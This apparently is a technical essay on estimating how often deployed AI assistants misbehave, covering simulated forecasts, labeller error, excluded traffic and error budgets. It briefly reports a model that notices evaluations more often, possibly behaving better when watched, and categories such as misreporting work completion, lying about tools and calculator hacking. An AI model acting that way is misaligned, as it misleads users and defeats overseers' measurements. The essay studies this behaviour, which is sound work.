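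Later models have made realism harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast of its misbehaviour rate is too low. Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, but a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

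### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers, who cannot replay a company's private conversations, can use the public WildChat dataset instead. In Williams and colleagues' test with three GPT-5 models, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

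For ordinary chat, this is a surprisingly good result from conversations that are two or three years old. WildChat does much worse on agent-related behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, and the errors in those six were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. Sheahan and Carroll's average error of 3.6 for all misalignment categories must therefore be a different kind of average, and a few very large errors probably account for most of the 37-fold difference.

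The six categories include Misrepresenting Work Completion and Lying About Tools, which are close to the deception in the running example. WildChat would therefore be a poor basis for forecasting the developer's rate. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Such conversations rarely include work that an assistant could misreport. As an encouraging exception, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as it had in real use.

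### Forecast and outcome share a labeller

All of these errors compare one flagged rate with another. Williams and colleagues used the same labellers for the simulated replies and the real ones, so a labeller's mistakes can affect both rates equally and leave no trace in the comparison. Suppose the developer forecasts 150 flags per 100,000 turns and then observes exactly 150. The true rate could be almost anything:

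| Labeller | Forecast | Observed flagged rate | True rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Makes no mistakes | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Has the error rates in the running example | 150 | 150 | 115 |
| Raises only false flags | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Raises no false flags but catches only 30% of cases | 150 | 150 | 500 |

Using the same labeller before and after release is still sensible, because switching would add a difference unrelated to the forecast. Agreement between the predicted and observed rates then shows that the simulation reproduces what the labeller flags in production. This is useful evidence about the tools, the conversation mix and the sample size, but not about whether the flags are correct.

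False flags can make a poor forecast look better than it is. Suppose the true rate is 40 per 100,000 turns in the simulation and 115 in production, so the simulation is too low by a factor of 2.9. With the running example's error rates, the labeller would flag about 91 of every 100,000 simulated turns and 150 of every 100,000 real ones, and the simulation would appear too low by a factor of only 1.6.

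A correct prediction of a rise or fall can be misleading for the same reason. In the October example, the flagged rate rose only because the new model's detailed lists caused more false flags. A good simulation would include those lists and forecast the rise. The developer would count the forecast as a success, although deception might not have increased.

OpenAI acknowledges in the July system card that its labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours, and that the labeller for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision than the others. Fabricated facts had the highest observed rate in the GPT-5.4 study, at 322 flags per 100,000. If the labeller had the same weakness then, a sizeable share of those flags could be false.

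Excluded traffic causes a similar problem, since the simulation and the later measurement leave out the same products and users. If deception were more common in the missing traffic, the forecast could match the later measurement and both would be too low. A definition that omits important cases, or software that removes evidence from every transcript, would also affect both rates.

Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on WildChat prompts, using an OpenAI model to judge all the replies. They warn that this judge may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in synthetic conversations, provided better evidence. The two methods ranked the 11 models they shared almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. But a judge that flagged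 twice as many replies as it should from every model would produce the same ranking, so this agreement supports the order of the models but not their rates.

### What an independent check would need

The most direct check is to have people read both sets of replies without telling them which are simulated. In the running example, readers could check all 150 flags from a simulation of 100,000 turns and 300 of the 600 flags from real traffic. If they confirmed 60% in each set, the ratio between the forecast and observed rates of confirmed cases would have a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.3. Those 450 readings would provide a useful test, but checking for missed cases would require reading thousands of unflagged turns from both sets, and the estimate would still be rough.

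A labeller from another company could provide a cheaper check by labelling all the replies in both sets. It might share some of the first labeller's mistakes, but a large disagreement would show where people should read. For some behaviours, software can replace the labeller. For example, it could compare the frequency of browser searches that contain only arithmetic in the simulation and in production. A difference would show that models use the simulated browser differently from the real one, but not whether the assistant had misled anyone.

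The outcome measurement should also cover traffic that the forecast left out. A forecast based on consumer chats might be accurate for those chats but inaccurate for a coding product, and only data from the coding product can show that.

The developer also has to preserve its forecasts in a form that someone can test later. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not check them fairly, because it had changed its simulation pipeline so much that the later production rates were not comparable. Williams and colleagues' fifth step therefore failed for the next model. To avoid this, the developer should deposit the forecasts, labeller versions, prompts and scoring code with an outside group before release. If it later improves the pipeline, it should run the old and new versions side by side until the old forecasts have been scored.

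An outside group should do the scoring too, because both clerical errors in the GPT-5.4 study favoured OpenAI's method. The main obstacle is access to private conversations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure on-site environment. If such assessors are allowed to read a random sample of real conversations, they could measure the labeller's errors directly. If they are allowed to see only OpenAI's labels, they could check the arithmetic and the timing of the forecasts, but they would miss the same labelling errors as OpenAI.

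## Adding up the errors and deciding what to improve

Comparing a forecast with its outcome doesn't reveal errors that affect both equally, so a developer has to look for each of these errors separately. The table below is the error budget for the running example's estimate of 115 deceptive turns per 100,000. All error sizes are per 100,000 turns.

| Source | Size | Direction of the error in the 115 | Evidence for the size | Cost of reducing it |
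|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases in the definition | Up to 7.5 | Either | Two readers split on 30 of 300 flagged turns | Low: settle those cases in the definition and reread them |
| Missing 20% of traffic | 11.5 too high to 46 too low | Probably too low | Assumption that the missing rate is half to three times the included rate | High: gain access to excluded products or recruit a panel |
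| Text preparation | 13 | Too low | Guess that preparation removes the evidence from one deceptive turn in ten | Low: plant 100 transcripts with known answers |
| False flags | 60 before correction | Too high | Readers rejected 120 of 300 flagged turns | None: the audit has already removed them |
| Chance in drawing and reading flagged turns | Standard error 5.6 | Either | Calculation from the counts | Moderate: label more turns and read the other 300 flags |
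| Chance in finding missed turns | Standard error 25 | Either, but it could be much further too low than too high | One missed turn in 4,000 readings | High: about 25,000 readings for a standard error of 10, or fewer with a good second screen |
| Reader mistakes | Up to 25 | Too high if the one missed turn was really honest | Nobody has checked | Very low: a second person reads one transcript |
| Counting mistakes | Unknown | Either | Nobody has checked | Low: a second person recomputes the figures |

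The easiest improvement is to have a second person read the one missed turn. If it turns out to be honest, the estimate falls to 90. That person should also recheck some of the turns that readers marked honest.

The 5.6 is based on the assumption that the flags came from many different users. Failed labels have no row of their own. If the software recorded them as unflagged, the audit of unflagged turns already covers them, and a separate row would count them twice.

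### Combining the errors

The usual rules for combining errors come from BIPM's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the reference work of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The analyst first corrects any known bias, as the audit did for false flags, and then expresses each remaining uncertainty as a standard deviation. Independent errors add in quadrature:

combined standard error = √(a² + b² + c² + …)

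For the two chance errors in the budget, this gives a total of 25.6. Squaring gives the largest error the most weight, so halving the smaller error of 5.6 would reduce the total only to 25.2. The guide also warns against relying on the usual 95% interval when the largest error is based on only a few observations. Here it is based on one transcript, so the exact-limit interval of 88 to 230 is safer.

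Quadrature gives the wrong answer when errors have a common cause. In an example from BIPM's guide, an engineer calibrates ten resistors against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. Adding the ten errors in quadrature, as if they were independent, would give 0.32 ohms. But if the standard is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction, so the correct figure is 1 ohm.

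Reusing a labeller every month causes the same problem. Suppose the developer estimates each month's rate of confirmed cases by subtracting September's false-flag rate of 60 from that month's flagged rate, then averages the twelve results. The false-flag rate has a standard error of about 5. Treating the months as independent would give the average a standard error of 2.3, but the correct figure is 5.3, because any error in the false-flag rate affects all twelve months. In a simulation, the analyst should draw one false-flag rate per run and apply it to every month.

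### Biases without a measured size

Missing traffic is harder to combine with the other errors because its size in the budget is an assumption. The developer can report the two kinds of uncertainty side by side:

- In eligible traffic, the estimated rate is 115 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 88 to 230.
- If the missing traffic has between half and three times that rate, the estimate for all traffic is between 104 and 161.

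The rules in BIPM's guide would allow the developer to combine these. If every value from 104 to 161 is equally likely, the range has a standard deviation of 16.6. Adding this to the 25.6 in quadrature gives 30.5, and an interval of 72 to 192 around the midpoint of 132. The upper end of this interval is below the 230 that chance alone allows, because the calculation treats the error in missed turns as symmetric. A reader also can't tell how much of the interval's width comes from an assumption that more sampling can't test.

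Probabilistic bias analysis, a method from epidemiology, merges the errors more carefully:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity, including those that nobody has measured.
2. Draw one value from each distribution and correct the estimate with them.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, then report the median and the middle 95% of the results.

For the running example, the developer could draw the missed-turn rate from a distribution based on the one transcript, and the ratio between the missing and included rates from a distribution between 0.5 and 3 that favours lower values. The median result would be about 130, with an interval of roughly 90 to 235. The mean would be higher, about 138, because the results are skewed. JCGM (2025), from the committee that maintains the metrology guide, notes that the mean of a skewed distribution can be far from the most probable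 value.

This method is useful because readers tend to ignore caveats without numbers, and few people can combine several ranges in their heads. The simulation also handles biases that multiply each other. However, the result depends heavily on the chosen distributions. If the developer allowed the missing rate to be up to ten times the included rate, the upper end would rise from about 235 to about 390 without any new data. A developer should publish the simulated interval only alongside the separate ranges, and show how it changes under other reasonable assumptions.

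Relins and Birks (2026) used a related simulation in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* to estimate how often UK police incidents involve vulnerable people. They split 2,977 incident logs into 3,850 text segments, labelled them with a small language model, and reviewed 250 segments. In each of 10,000 runs, they resampled the reviewed segments, calculated how often reviewers had changed each kind of label, and changed labels across the whole collection at those rates.

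| Indicator | Raw rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% to 26.7% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% to 10.3% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% to 4.0% |

The corrections are large, and their direction is convincing because reviewers rejected so many of the model's weaker findings. But the homelessness interval is too narrow. Reviewers found no missed cases among the 171 segments that the model marked as showing no evidence, so no simulated run could contain one. By the rule of three, up to about 1.8% of such segments could still be misses, which is large compared with an estimate of 2.9%. The police force also removed 6.9% of the words to protect privacy, and the simulation doesn't account for any evidence lost that way.

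### Which error is largest

What to improve depends mainly on how common the behaviour is. The next table keeps the running example's design and changes only the true rate. The labeller processes 400,000 turns with 78% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.06%. People read 4,000 unflagged turns and 300 flagged ones, or all the flagged ones if there are fewer than 300. The missing 20% of traffic is assumed to have between half and three times the rate of the included traffic, with every resulting overall rate equally likely. Each entry is the typical size of the error as a percentage of the true rate.

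| True rate | Labeller's errors with no audit | Chance in drawing the sample | Missed turns after the audit | Missing traffic | Largest after the audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 21% | 0.5% | 2% | 21% | Missing traffic |
| 1% | 16% | 1.6% | 7% | 21% | Missing traffic |
| 100 per 100,000 | 38% | 5% | 23% | 21% | Missed turns, narrowly |
| 10 per 100,000 | 580% | 16% | 74% | 21% | Missed turns |
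| 1 per 100,000 | 6,000% | 50% | 230% | 21% | Missed turns |

Random sampling error is never the largest error, although it is the one that published intervals usually cover. Without an audit, the labeller's mistakes cause at least about as much error as missing traffic for common behaviours, and far more for rare ones. After an audit, turns the labeller misses and missing traffic cause about equal error at a rate of around 125 per 100,000, close to the running example's 115. For very rare behaviours, the 230% figure understates the practical difficulty. At 1 per 100,000, fewer than one audit in 100 would find any missed turns, and the developer could say only that the labeller misses at most 75 per 100,000.

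**Common behaviours.** The definition can matter even more than missing traffic, and its effect doesn't shrink as the behaviour becomes more common. Control-room staff had flagged only 12% of the incidents that Relins and Birks studied as involving mental health, about half the corrected rate of 22.9%. Many flagged incidents had no relevant evidence in the text, while other incidents with clear evidence had no flag. Staff may have used information from elsewhere or applied the flags inconsistently. The two measures differ by about 11 percentage points, much more than the statistical uncertainty in the corrected rate.

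When two models are compared, errors that affect both equally partly cancel, so the largest remaining error is usually a difference in how the labeller treats them, as in the October example. The harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can also affect the comparison. Messing reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, using results from 17 models under six harnesses. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. After he allowed for variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

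In agent traffic, long sessions give the labeller many more chances to make mistakes. Williams and colleagues note that a session can involve hundreds of tool calls. If a labeller judged 300 steps separately, each with a false-positive rate of 0.06%, it would wrongly flag about 16% of honest sessions. Missing data is also a serious problem. The roughly 120,000 internal coding sessions that Williams and colleagues used came only from traffic for which they had the complete state of the code, and sessions that depend on outside systems are probably less likely to qualify. False flags seem most likely to be the largest error in per-session rates, but the error from missing evidence could be just as large if the logs are incomplete.

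For outside researchers with public data, the largest error usually comes from the mismatch between public and private conversations. A forecast of 115 per 100,000 from 100,000 public conversations has a sampling error of about 9%. But in Sheahan and Carroll's test, it took a factor of about 11 to cover 95% of forecasts, which gives a range from about 10 to 1,260 per 100,000. More conversations from the same source would barely narrow that range. Public data is somewhat more useful for ranking models. Within each category, the WildChat ranking had an average correlation of 0.57 with the production ranking. Very rare behaviours are an exception, because 100,000 conversations may not contain a single case.

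### Spending the next 4,000 readings

Suppose the developer can pay for another 4,000 human readings. If a reading costs as much as 900 labels from the language model, the same money would label another 3.6 million turns. Suppose also that the missing 20% of traffic consists of a coding product with 12% of all turns and opted-out users with 8%. The developer could:

- label the extra 3.6 million turns;
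- use a second screen to find suspicious unflagged turns, then read 1,000 of those and 3,000 others;
- run the labeller inside the coding product and read 300 flagged and 3,700 unflagged turns there.

The table gives the typical errors per 100,000 that would remain, assuming that the second screen catches 88% of the turns the labeller missed and that the coding product has three times the included rate.

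| Use of the money | Chance | Missing traffic | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing more | 26 | 24 | 35 |
| More labels | 25 | 24 | 35 |
| Readings with a second screen | 10 | 24 | 26 |
| Readings in the coding product | 23 | 10 | 25 |
| Half the readings on each | 13 | 10 | 16 |

More labels would barely reduce the combined error. The two reading plans are about equally good, but splitting the readings between them is much better than choosing either, because once one large error has shrunk, the other makes up nearly all of the total and reducing the first further has little effect. Reading 4,000 more unflagged turns at random, without a screen, would leave a combined error of 30.

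The last column combines measured and assumed errors, so it is unsuitable as a published margin of error. It is still useful for choosing between plans if the choice stays the same under other plausible assumptions. For example, the second screen would be the better choice if the missing traffic had nearly the same rate as the rest. The second screen would also be the only workable one of the two reading plans if customers refused to let anyone read the coding product's transcripts.

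### Incomplete budgets

Survey researchers have long objected that hardly anyone measures total survey error in full, as Groves and Lyberg concede. An incomplete error budget could even do harm by drawing attention to the errors that are easiest to measure. Similarly, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that machine-learning research on measuring uncertainty has largely ignored missing data, data quality and the way people produce the data.

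An incomplete budget can still show which improvement to make first. *Responsible AI to Advance Survey Design and Data Collection* (Yan, 2026) recommends using the framework to weigh errors against costs and to look for new errors that AI introduces. Neither use requires a complete total. Messing provides some evidence that rankings from partial measurements can be reliable. In his main simulation, a small pilot study identified the most effective design change every time. In a test with multiple-choice questions, he used pilot results to divide a fixed number of model calls between new questions and new prompts. Repeating each question three times instead produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

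A pilot can rank only the sources of error it varies. Messing's pilots compare judges, prompts and questions, so they could not show that missing traffic matters most. The developer therefore needs a row in the error budget for every known source, even if its size is a guess, and should work out how large each guessed error would have to be to change the plan. For example, text preparation would have to hide the evidence in about 18% of deceptive turns to cause an error of 25 per 100,000, as large as the standard error from missed turns. Planting 100 transcripts would show whether a loss of that size is plausible. If an unmeasured error could change the decision and is cheap to test, the developer should test it before paying for thousands of readings.

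### A reporting checklist

The checklist below covers what a reader needs to judge a published rate. The right-hand column applies it to Williams and colleagues' figure of 4.6 extremism labels per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4.

| What to report | The 4.6 figure |
|---|---|
| Definition, with borderline cases | One-line description of the category |
| Unit and denominator | Final assistant turns sampled from ChatGPT conversations |
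| Target population, dates and exclusions | Dates and a list of exclusions |
| Share of traffic that each exclusion removes | Not given |
| Labeller, prompt and settings | GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, with a fixed prompt |
| Sample size and number of flags | About 700,000 turns; the rate implies about 32 flags |
| Interval, and the errors it covers | One standard error, for chance in the sample only |
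| Precision and sensitivity, with intervals | Not given, although the researchers had validated the labeller |
| Failed labels and effects of text preparation | Not given |
| Range for biases that remain | Not given; a warning that the rates best describe the filtered traffic |
| Changes made after seeing the results | Corrections to the forecasts, disclosed in detail |

The paper is unusually open about its sample and its mistakes, but the exact interval of 3.1 to 6.5 cases per 100,000 turns doesn't account for labelling errors or excluded traffic. If only half the flags were correct, the rate of confirmed cases would be 2.3. If the labeller also missed one case in every 20,000 turns, the total rate would be 7.3.

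OpenAI could resolve the question about false flags by having two people read the 32 or so flagged turns, which would probably take less than a day. Checking for missed cases would take far more work, since ruling out a miss rate of one in 20,000 would require reading about 60,000 random unflagged turns and finding no missed cases. A second screen could pick out which turns to read first, but readers would learn more about extremism in ChatGPT from even a modest search than from labelling another 700,000 conversations.
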